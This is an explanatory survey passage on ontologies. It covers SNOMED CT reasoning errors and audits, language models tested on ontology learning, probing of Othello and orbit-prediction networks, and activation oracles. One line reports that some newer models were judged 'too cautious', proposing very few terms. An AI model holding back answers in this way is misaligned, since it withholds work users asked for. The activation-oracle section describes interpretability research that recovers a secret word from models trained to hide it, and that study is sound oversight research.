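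The first rule means that anything with an exact location also has that location in the ordinary sense. The second means that anything located in a part is also located in the whole, so an injury located in a finger counts as an injury to the hand. Definitions of amputations use the exact location instead. The reasoner can conclude that a finger amputation took place in the hand, but not that the entire hand was its exact location, so a finger amputation no longer counts as a hand amputation.

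When the team tried this on SNOMED CT's anatomy, the number of concepts fell from 54,380 to 18,125, and the time to classify them fell from 900 seconds to 19. The team had not yet tested the change on the whole ontology, where other definitions refer to the old S and P concepts.

Baader and colleagues later found a gap in the repair. Even if editors define the old concepts in terms of the new roles, the reasoner can no longer derive that FingerS is a kind of HandP. One more rule restores the link, but it creates a circular dependency between roles that OWL 2, the standard web language for ontologies, doesn't allow, though their own reasoner could handle it. The triplets are still in use, and SNOMED International updated its reference file for them in July 2026. SNOMED International's *Additional Logic Features* now also describes the alternative of declaring "part of" transitive, which would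 let a classifier infer that an entire finger is part of the entire upper limb.

### Tracing a conclusion to its axioms

Finding the six responsible axioms by hand would have been very hard, since the 2005 release had 379,704. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn automated the search. The simplest method tries removing each axiom in turn and leaves it out if the conclusion still follows. The axioms that remain are a minimal explanation. This method had not finished after 24 hours. A faster version, which discards half the axioms at a time when it can, took 26 minutes.

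They solved this by starting from the concept in question and collecting only the axioms it could lead to, directly or through other concepts. For amputation of a finger, it took 0.04 seconds to collect 57 axioms and another half a second to reduce them to the essential six. In a sample of 27,477 subsumptions, the average explanation contained about seven axioms and 78 percent contained ten or fewer, which is short enough for a person to check.

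These explanations are also strong evidence of which axioms cause a conclusion. When a conclusion has only one minimal explanation, deleting any axiom in it removes the conclusion, and an inspector can confirm this by running the reasoner again. About 68 percent of the sampled conclusions, including the amputation error, had only one minimal explanation. The others had at least two, so the same conclusion might still follow from other axioms after an editor fixed a faulty one.

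However, the method starts only when someone doubts a conclusion. The 2005 release implied more than five million subsumptions, and the software could not identify which of them would surprise a surgeon.

### What an audit found

In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (2011), Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider looked for such surprises in SNOMED CT's hierarchy, which they needed for two practical projects. They examined how it treated the concepts in a published list of core medical problems and found errors involving some of the most common diagnoses. SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. It failed to classify myocardial infarction (heart attack) as ischemic heart disease, the group of conditions in which the heart gets too little blood. It also handled complications of high blood pressure inconsistently.

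Most of the problems were systematic. Some came from the general patterns that SNOMED CT used for anatomy, so one fault could affect many concepts. The auditors traced errors to their causes by changing a suspected axiom, reclassifying, and checking that only the intended conclusions changed. In many cases they could not have found the cause without a classifier. They saw description logic as "both part of the problem and part of the solution", because it spreads mistakes and corrections equally widely through the hierarchy.

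The audit took less than three person-months. The auditors estimated that a small team could check the whole core list thoroughly in under two years, which would cover a high fraction of all uses of SNOMED CT. This is little work compared with building the ontology, but it requires people who understand both medicine and description logic. The auditors concluded that the hierarchy was not then reliable enough for either project without significant changes. They called their study preliminary and acknowledged that experts might disagree on some points. The study describes SNOMED CT as it was around 2010, so it can't show how many of these errors remain.

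### What a reasoner can't find

Reasoners for richer logics can report contradictions, but a reasoner for plain EL never will, because EL can't express "not". In a world with a single object that belongs to every concept and has every relation to itself, every EL statement is true, even "every finger is a kidney", so no set of EL statements can contradict itself. Editors can use a richer logic to state that nothing is both a finger and a kidney, but they have to think of adding that statement. If the ontology also implies that every finger is a kidney, the reasoner can then report that nothing can be a finger. Rector and colleagues similarly recommended that editors run a collection of tests for every known error after each major set of changes.

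Omissions, such as the missing link between heart attacks and ischemic heart disease, are harder to find because they produce no strange conclusion for anyone to notice. *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) describes two errors that human reviewers found but SNOMED CT's classifier did not detect, a missing "is a kind of" link and a duplicate concept. A reasoner treats two concepts as the same only if the axioms imply that each is a kind of the other. If editors enter one disease twice and define both entries only partially, the reasoner cannot infer that they are the same.

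Even if the hierarchy were perfect, clinicians might not use it as its editors intended. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* warns that a clinician may record cancer with a code meant for describing tissue under a microscope, which belongs to a different branch. A search of the disease branch would then miss the patient. Researchers may also disagree with the hierarchy for good reasons. For example, some diabetes studies might include diabetes that arises in pregnancy, while others might need to exclude it. Old records may also contain codes that SNOMED CT has since retired, some of which had more than one meaning.

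SNOMED CT therefore does well on readability and causal role, provided the reader knows what names such as "hand structure" mean. It also does well on one part of stability, because any correct EL reasoner will derive the same hierarchy from the same axioms. It does less well on coverage, because the axioms account for everything the reasoner concludes but not for what a particular doctor meant by choosing a code.

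### Whether language models can do the writing

Building an ontology takes a lot of expert labor, so researchers have tested whether language models can do some of it, in work known as ontology learning. *When Does Bigger Help?* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza, 2026) compared 13 models on four ontologies, two biomedical and two from materials science. The three tasks were assigning a term to a class, finding "is a kind of" links, and finding other relations. For each question, a search program retrieved the ten most similar entries from the ontology, and the model used them to answer.

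The study scored answers by precision (P), the share of a model's proposals that match the ontology, and recall (R), the share of the ontology's entries that the model proposed. The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), is high only if both are high. The table gives the best F1 score any model achieved, out of 100.

| Ontology | Assigning terms to classes | Finding "is a kind of" links | Finding other relations |
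|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions (MFOEM) | 71.8 | 42.0 | 16.8 |
| Biomedical investigations (OBI) | 79.0 | 36.1 | Not tested |
| Materials science (MatWerk) | 76.2 | 39.5 | 19.5 |
| Materials data science (MDS) | Not tested | 14.5 | 4.1 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored best on links between emotions, with 34 percent precision and 55 percent recall. If an editor reviewed 100 of its proposed links, about 34 would match the ontology, and its full set of proposals would miss nearly half of the ontology's links. Some of the other 66 may be true links that the ontology lacks or records only indirectly, since the test checks proposals only against the ontology. Four Qwen models ranging from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters had exactly the same recall on this task, which suggests that low recall was partly due to the search step the models shared.

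Larger models mostly improved precision. The small Qwen models accepted far too many candidates. On materials science terms, precision doubled from 22 percent with the 9-billion-parameter model to 44 percent with the 27-billion-parameter model. A still larger Qwen model, which uses only some of its 122 billion parameters for each input, was better at finding links but worse at assigning terms. Newer releases were not always better. Babaei Giglou and colleagues suggest that the GPT-5.6 models had become too cautious, and cite one that identified only 5 percent of the emotion terms, or one of 19. With so few terms, modest differences between models on this task mean little.

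Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) built a broader test, *OntoURL*, with 58,981 questions from 40 ontologies in eight fields. Its 15 tasks cover understanding what an ontology states, reasoning about what follows from it, and learning, which means writing parts of one. They evaluated 20 open models. The table shows the best results among the 16 general and ontology-trained models in their main comparison, where the models received no worked examples.

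| Ability | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Definition of a class | 89.1 |
| | Relation between classes | 94.1 |
| | What a property applies to | 84.3 |
| | Class of an individual | 92.6 |
| | Definition of an individual | 90.0 |
| Reasoning | Inferred relation between classes | 92.1 |
| | Constraints on properties | 95.5 |
| | Inferred class of an individual | 77.5 |
| | Applying if-then rules | 75.6 |
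| | Description logic | 68.9 |
| Learning | Writing a definition | 10.3 |
| | Building a hierarchy | 1.6 |
| | Building relations | 0.2 |
| | Building constraints | 1.5 |
| | Matching two ontologies | 21.6 |

Scores for understanding and reasoning are percentages of correct answers, while scores for the learning tasks measure overlap with a reference answer, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Models failed many of the learning tasks because their output was incorrectly formatted, so the near-zero scores partly reflect formatting rather than errors about the subject. Providing a few worked examples helped modestly.

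The results for description logic are more informative. The questions are true or false, so guessing would get about half right if the two answers were equally common. Qwen2.5 scored 67.9 percent with 3 billion parameters and 68.4 percent with 72 billion, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored highest. Size helped much more on questions about explicit definitions. All these models date from before mid-2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models reason. There is also less need for a language model to do this reasoning itself, because it can pass the axioms to a reasoner.

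### Checking a model's answers against an ontology

Several projects already run a reasoner on ontologies that language models write. According to Babaei Giglou and colleagues, the NeOn-GPT system has models draft an ontology, then runs automated checks on it, including two reasoners. Every model it used produced shallow hierarchies in which each concept had only one parent. In another project, ChatGPT produced ontologies that were highly consistent but flat, with few attributes. An ontology with few statements is unlikely to contradict itself, so passing a consistency check is weak evidence of quality. A third project, OLIVE, combines a reasoner with people who correct relations that the model invented.

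An ontology can also be used to check a model's claims. The reasoning questions in OntoURL do this, using a reasoner called HermiT to derive facts that the ontology implies but doesn't state. An ontology in plain EL can confirm that one concept is a kind of another, but it can never refute such a claim, because EL can't express "not". A checker could instead reject every claim the ontology doesn't imply, but it would then reject true claims that the ontology omits. For example, it would have rejected the correct claim that a heart attack is a form of ischemic heart disease, because the version of SNOMED CT that Rector and colleagues audited didn't imply it. Errors in an ontology can also lead a checker to accept false claims. The 2005 release of SNOMED CT implied that the loss of a finger was the amputation of a hand, so a model that said this would have passed.

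The same confusion of parts with kinds appears in Zhang and colleagues' explanation of ontological reasoning. They report that the Plant Ontology classifies the testa as a kind of seed coat, the seed coat as a kind of seed, and the seed as a kind of plant embryo, and conclude that the testa is a kind of plant embryo. The logic is valid, but a seed coat is part of a seed, and the embryo grows inside the seed. Experts who reviewed a sample of OntoURL's questions judged over 95 percent of them correct, so errors like this may be rare in the test. But if this one were in the answer key, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

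## Othello and planetary orbits: testing networks for a model of their world

People chose the categories in Cyc and SNOMED CT, so an inspector can start from their symbols, but a trained network consists only of numbers. To find out whether those numbers contain an ontology, researchers often start with a domain where they already know what a good ontology would include. An ontology of the board game Othello would include squares and the discs on them, and one of planetary motion would include masses, positions, velocities and forces. Researchers have trained networks to continue sequences from both domains, then looked for these things inside the networks.

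### A network that never saw a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. One move can flip discs in several directions. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board, not just the previous move, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out.

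In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 moves, such as C5 or D6, and the network learned to predict the next one. The data contained no rules or pictures of the board, and nothing indicated that C4 is next to C5. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because a network trained without the quarter of the game tree that opens with C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

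The network could have learned a long list of correlations between moves, or it could be keeping track of the board. To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that here predict from an activation whether a given square is black, white or empty. They ran the network on games for which they knew the board, recorded its activations after each move, and tested the probes on activations not used in training. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The table gives the share of squares that each kind of probe got wrong at the layer where it did best.

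| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. The probe might be computing the board itself, because activations that merely recorded the list of moves would contain enough information to reconstruct it, and a flexible enough probe could learn to do so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises this doubt about the nonlinear probes. The untrained network is a partial control, because its activations also carry traces of the moves, yet the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong there. Training must have made the board much easier to read, though the comparison does not show how much the probe still had to compute.

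The other problem is that the network may not use the information a probe finds. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could find the board in an Othello network with only one layer, but changing what the probe found did not change the predicted moves accordingly. The same kind of change did alter the predicted moves accordingly in a network with four layers.

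### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal board by editing it. If the probe read a white disc on E6, for example, they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe read a black disc there. As the network finished its computation, they repeated the edit in each remaining layer, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still carry the original board. If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal with a black disc on E6, even though the list of moves it received has not changed.

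*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the logic with a crow that calls out legal Othello moves. Someone rearranges the pieces while the crow is away, and when it returns, it calls a move that is legal only in the new position. This would be hard to explain if the crow were ignoring the position of the pieces.

For each of 1,000 edits, the team counted the legal moves on the edited board and took the same number of the network's top predictions. They counted as errors any illegal moves in that list and any legal moves missing from it. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in the list pushes out a legal one, so any edit with errors has at least two, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94 percent of the edits had none. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board. The average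 there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The network can't have learned what to do with these boards by memorizing similar games, so this is strong evidence that it derives moves from the discs.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Because the linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the probes had failed because of the categories they were trained to predict. They used the same network but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). On their test games, linear probes were right about 75 percent of the time when classifying squares as black, white or empty, and 99.6 percent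 of the time when classifying them as mine, yours or empty.

The change of labels matters because a linear probe cannot identify black discs from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe for black computes a weighted sum, am + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with a black disc give a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two cases with a white disc give a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No weights can meet both conditions. A nonlinear probe can identify black discs from m and t, but then the probe itself is translating the network's categories into the investigator's.

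Legal moves in Othello depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, so a network that represents ownership directly can apply the same procedure on every turn. The investigators classified the discs as black or white, as an outside observer naturally would, and this made the representation of the board in the network's activations look more complicated than it was.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activation in each layer. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the more elaborate method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, a feature nobody had listed in advance.

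The network seems to have more than one way to find a move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the 30th move onward, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often toward the end of the game. They suggest that late in a game, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, the network may use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square is on the border or is surrounded by discs of the player about to move. Editing the board in these endgames still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors. A reading that mentions only the board would therefore have incomplete coverage.

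### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler discovered in the 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicts where a planet will be but does not explain why. Isaac Newton later explained it with a law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The law applies to many problems besides orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also arrives at Newton's account of them.

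They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote the planets' positions as sequences. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to continue the sequences. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

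The team then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a new task. The new task was to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, given the true force at 1 percent of the points. The predictions at the other points were poor. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A program then searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions, in a procedure called symbolic regression. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One was

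F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. For comparison, the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data and the search program were good enough to find it.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The test partly measures whether a model guesses that the numbers are forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

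### The inductive bias probe

A single failure might have a cause specific to that task, so the team also developed a general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when the data allow many. For example, someone who has the concept of a mammal and learns that dogs and whales have a certain enzyme may guess that bats have it too. The team uses the probe to look for evidence of an ontology in guesses of this kind.

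The study's simplest example is a marker that moves along a row of five positions, starting at the first. The network sees sequences of "left", "right" and "stay". The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test then works as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1. Position 2 might get a 1 and position 3 a 0.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
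3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences across all the copies.

If the network organizes sequences by position, each copy should give two sequences that end in the same position the same label, whatever it is. The first score measures how often that happens, and the second measures how often sequences that end in different positions get different labels. Both are necessary, because a network that always output 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail completely on the second. The team rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Since the test depends only on whether two sequences lead to the same position, it doesn't matter whether the network represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Two boards with the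 same player to move that match in terms of "mine" and "yours" also match in terms of colors.

For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the invented labels are numbers that depend on it. The measure of how similarly the fine-tuned copies treat two inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))²

where m(x) is a copy's prediction for x, and the average is over all 100 copies. The team compared this with the same quantity for an "oracle", a model that received the true state. If the network relied on Newton's quantities, it would treat two inputs alike whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

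The transformer scored 0.48 on the row of five positions for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, although 99.9 percent of its top predictions were legal moves. An untrained one scored higher on both, at 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network organize new tasks around the board. The Othello scores come from 210 openings that use the same ten moves in different orders, so the scores may not represent later stages of the game.

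Another result in the same study is more favorable. After fine-tuning to report which color had more discs on the board, the Othello transformer was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a transformer that had not learned the game first. Its earlier training was therefore useful for at least some new questions about the board.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network's guesses distinguished between different boards with exactly the same legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 for telling such boards apart, and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. It seems to group boards partly by which moves are legal next, which is what it was trained to predict.

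Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this pattern to the training signal. They divided the squares on each board into those that affect which moves are legal next and those that don't. Linear probes decoded the first group more accurately in every layer. Training to predict the next move directly rewards representing only these squares, but the network also learns the others indirectly. Later predictions can draw on what the network computed earlier in the game, and the network applies the same weights at every move, so a calculation that is useful at one point also runs where it isn't needed. This helps reconcile the two sets of findings on Othello. The network does represent the board, as Li and colleagues found, but less reliably for squares that don't matter to the next move.

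### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

The inductive bias probe changes the network's weights, and *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this can erase the knowledge the probe is meant to test for. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and tried several methods of reading the force on a planet from the network. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the range of the training data.

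| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Full fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Speed and distance became harder to read there, while mass did not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. A network can do well on such data by using shortcuts that fail on other data.

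Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. The team tested networks that had been trained to simulate supernovas but did so badly. A linear probe for total internal energy correctly reflected this, with an average error of 140 percent. After full fine-tuning the error fell to 18 percent, because the network had learned to predict the energy during the test.

This is a serious objection to using fine-tuning to find out what a network already contains, but it does not overturn the original result. The linear probe shows that information about force is present, but the team did not edit that information to see whether the predicted orbits changed. The formula they extracted from the probe has a term in 1/r², but it also has a leftover term and lacks Newton's product of the two masses. The narrow data can explain the poor force predictions for our solar system, which has only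 one star. It explains the five strange formulas less well, since Vafa and colleagues took those from systems whose stars varied in mass. Their question was also practical, because people normally adapt such networks to new tasks, and information about distance can't help with a new task if adapting the network erases it.

### Newton or Kepler, depending on the design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear fit from its representations of the symbols accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates,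 and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. They argue that a network can't compute gravity without a good measure of distance. However, the 86 percent describes only the input symbols, and Internò and colleagues found that force became easier to read in deeper layers, so later processing may partly compensate for the rough representation of position.

The team then trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added to make them robust to their own errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's theory needs only two. If a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is a short time step, then approximately

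next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

With two past positions, linear probes accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in force and about 90 percent of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse. With 100 past positions, the figures were about 90 percent for force and 99.8 percent for the ellipse. Limiting the network's memory moved it from something like Kepler's description to something like Newton's.

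The network that resembled Kepler made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the network with the clearer representation of force. The experiment was simpler than the original, with one planet per sequence and a central body that always had the same mass, so these networks never had to learn how force depends on mass. The evidence also comes from probes, and an accurate reading of force doesn't prove that the network uses force to predict the orbit, since force here depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input.

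### When good prediction is evidence of an ontology

A network's accuracy is evidence that it draws a distinction if it could not predict so well without it. In the middle of an Othello game, a network that ignored who owned each disc would often suggest illegal moves. An error rate of 0.01 percent is therefore good evidence that a network tracks ownership in some form, even before anyone trains a probe. The same error rate is poor evidence that it tracks squares that don't affect the next move. Accurate predictions of orbits are also poor evidence that a network represents forces, because it can predict orbits using ellipses.

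Ontologies that fit the old data equally well can make different predictions under new conditions. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested this with simulated shops, using networks that forecast sales to predict the effect of changing the price. If shops raise prices when demand is high, a network can forecast well by treating a high price as a sign of high demand, but then be wrong about the effect of raising the price. More data improved the forecasts whether or not prices responded to demand, but it improved the predictions about price changes only when they did not. The networks that forecast most accurately were sometimes the worst at predicting the effects of price changes.

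An ontology also includes relations, and a probe that reads objects correctly may miss errors in how the network predicts they will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a faithful model of an environment by two conditions. The network's internal state must preserve everything about the true state, and predicting the next internal state must give the same result as observing the next true state and encoding it. In one demonstration, they gave a model a perfect encoding of a pole balanced on a cart but added noise to its predictions of how the pole moves. Probes still read the current state perfectly, but the model's performance fell. They also found that some trained networks controlling simple simulated machines performed well even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps, because other parts of the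 networks had learned to choose good actions anyway.

Editing the board in Othello-GPT is stronger evidence because it tests the relation between the arrangement of discs and the legal moves. No comparable edit has yet shown that an orbit network computes a planet's path from the force on it. Even a good edit needs someone to propose what to look for, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test can only compare a network with an ontology that the investigator supplies. A network that fails may have no coherent ontology, or may have one that nobody has thought to test.

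## Language models asked what exists

An Othello network outputs only moves, but a language model can answer questions in English, so an inspector can ask it what kinds of things exist. The inspector can also train a second model to describe the first model's activations in words. Both methods produce statements that are easy to read, but it is harder to check whether they are true of the model.

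### A taxonomy from ChatGPT's answers

Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, treated text from ChatGPT 3.5 as a theory and identified its ontological commitments. They did not assume that the model had concepts, comparing it to a parrot trained to say "There are possible worlds!", which nobody would credit with a view on possible worlds. They therefore defined commitment for texts, as Quine's test does. A text is committed to a category if it logically entails that things in that category exist. An ontology of the text is a set of sentences about how those categories relate, and the set should contradict the text as little as possible.

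When they asked ChatGPT for its most general categories, it gave categories from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily the ones it used elsewhere. They got further with indirect questions, such as "What is the difference between a monkey and a hammer?" ChatGPT replied that one is a living organism and the other an inanimate object, although the question had mentioned neither category. Follow-up questions explored the boundaries, for example by asking whether shadows are inanimate objects. Köhler and Neuhaus varied the wording, kept the categories that ChatGPT used consistently in different contexts, and arranged them in a hierarchy under "entity":

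- Concrete entities
  - Objects, either natural (birds, stones) or artificial (tools)
  - Occurrences, including actions (a skateboarder's kickflip) and phenomena (birds flying south in winter)
- Abstract entities
  - Concepts, such as time
  - Values, such as moral values
  - Processes, such as photosynthesis
  - Characteristics, such as the roundness of apples in general
- Features, such as the roundness of one particular apple, which may be concrete or abstract

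Much of this would be familiar to ontology builders, but some of it is odd. In ChatGPT's answers, a kickflip is concrete, but a skateboard ride is a process and therefore abstract, even though processes consist of actions. Köhler and Neuhaus also looked for positions on classic metaphysical questions. For example, ChatGPT did not count a duck and the table it sits on together as a third object.

ChatGPT answered other questions inconsistently. Asked the same question in two conversations, it classified a shadow as a concrete entity in one and denied this in the other. It treated a coin as both concrete and abstract, where an ontologist would separate the coin from the value it represents. It agreed that the late actor Kirk Douglas is the father of Michael Douglas, but when asked whether this entails that Kirk Douglas exists, it first said yes, then said that he "no longer exists in the physical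 sense". Developers can make a model give the same answer every time to the same prompt, but a small change in wording may still reverse the answer.

These shifts complicate the definition of commitment. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so a text that both asserts and denies that shadows are concrete would also be committed to the existence of unicorns. Keeping only the consistent categories avoids this, but then the taxonomy looks stable partly because its makers left out what was unstable. Köhler and Neuhaus report that most answers were consistent but give no count, so it is unclear how much of ChatGPT's usage the taxonomy covers.

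### Humans, trees and defaults

Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, were more interested in what chatbots leave out. They put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard, asking each question once. The questions fell into four categories:

- what an ontology is
- what ontology the chatbot and its training data rely on
- topics where the answer rests on unstated assumptions, such as "What is a human?"
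- whether the chatbot can identify the assumptions in its own answers

All four chatbots first described humans as biological individuals. Bard described them as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western ontologies. When the chatbots listed philosophical positions, they tended to name Western schools individually but group others under headings such as "African ontologies". Haghighi and colleagues concluded that a model's training data can contain other ontologies that don't appear in its usual answers. Adding more varied data might therefore not change the answers much.

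Haghighi and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree. It drew symmetrical branches on an isolated trunk, with no visible roots. The picture changed little when the request mentioned that the user was from Iran, or when the request was in Persian. To them, this raises the question of where a tree ends, since its roots connect it to fungi and other trees that it exchanges nutrients with.

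A picture without roots is weak evidence about what a model classifies as a tree, because people who know about roots also tend to draw only what is above ground. The picture shows the model's default output, which another prompt may change. The chatbots' descriptions of themselves are even weaker evidence. Bard's output stated that its "internal model of the world refines and adjusts" as it encounters new data, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Each question was also asked only once, so a consistent pattern can't be distinguished from a chance result, and Haghighi and colleagues present their exercise as exploratory. Much stronger models have since replaced the chatbots in both studies, so the particular inconsistencies may have disappeared.

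A model may also draw distinctions that questioning does not reveal. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. They then replaced the texts with another model's descriptions of Qwen's activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the texts for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. Its activations evidently carried information that it did not use when answering from the texts. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate from the texts alone, so its activations had less to add.

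### Training a second model to read the first

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers run the original model on a text, record its activations, and add them to the copy's internal values at reserved places in a prompt. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The team trained each oracle on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded passage.

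Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier technique for reading activations. They also trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then recorded activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favorite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time. The prompt did not contain the answers, so the oracles must have picked up some of what the models had learned. The researchers warn that oracles often guess because they are not trained to express uncertainty.

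In ordinary use, the text given to the original model often contains the answer, which makes an oracle's success harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. If the text is about a vet weighing a rabbit, the oracle can report "a rabbit" by recovering the sentence. That answer reveals little about how the original model classifies rabbits. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

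Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the answers easier to check by limiting what the second model receives. An encoder scores each activation a against 32,768 learned directions and passes on

a′ = E · TopK(Wa + b)

Here W holds the directions, b adjusts their scores, and TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero. E turns the remaining scores into input numbers for the second model, the decoder. The decoder receives these numbers and a question, but not the original activation. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to pick out concepts that are useful for many questions.

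To train both parts, the team cut web text into three short segments. The model under study, Llama 3.1 8B, read the first two, and the decoder had to predict the third from the concepts active in the second. The team then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its users. A separate automated procedure labeled each concept by the passages that activated it most, so an inspector can compare the decoder's answer with the labels of the active concepts.

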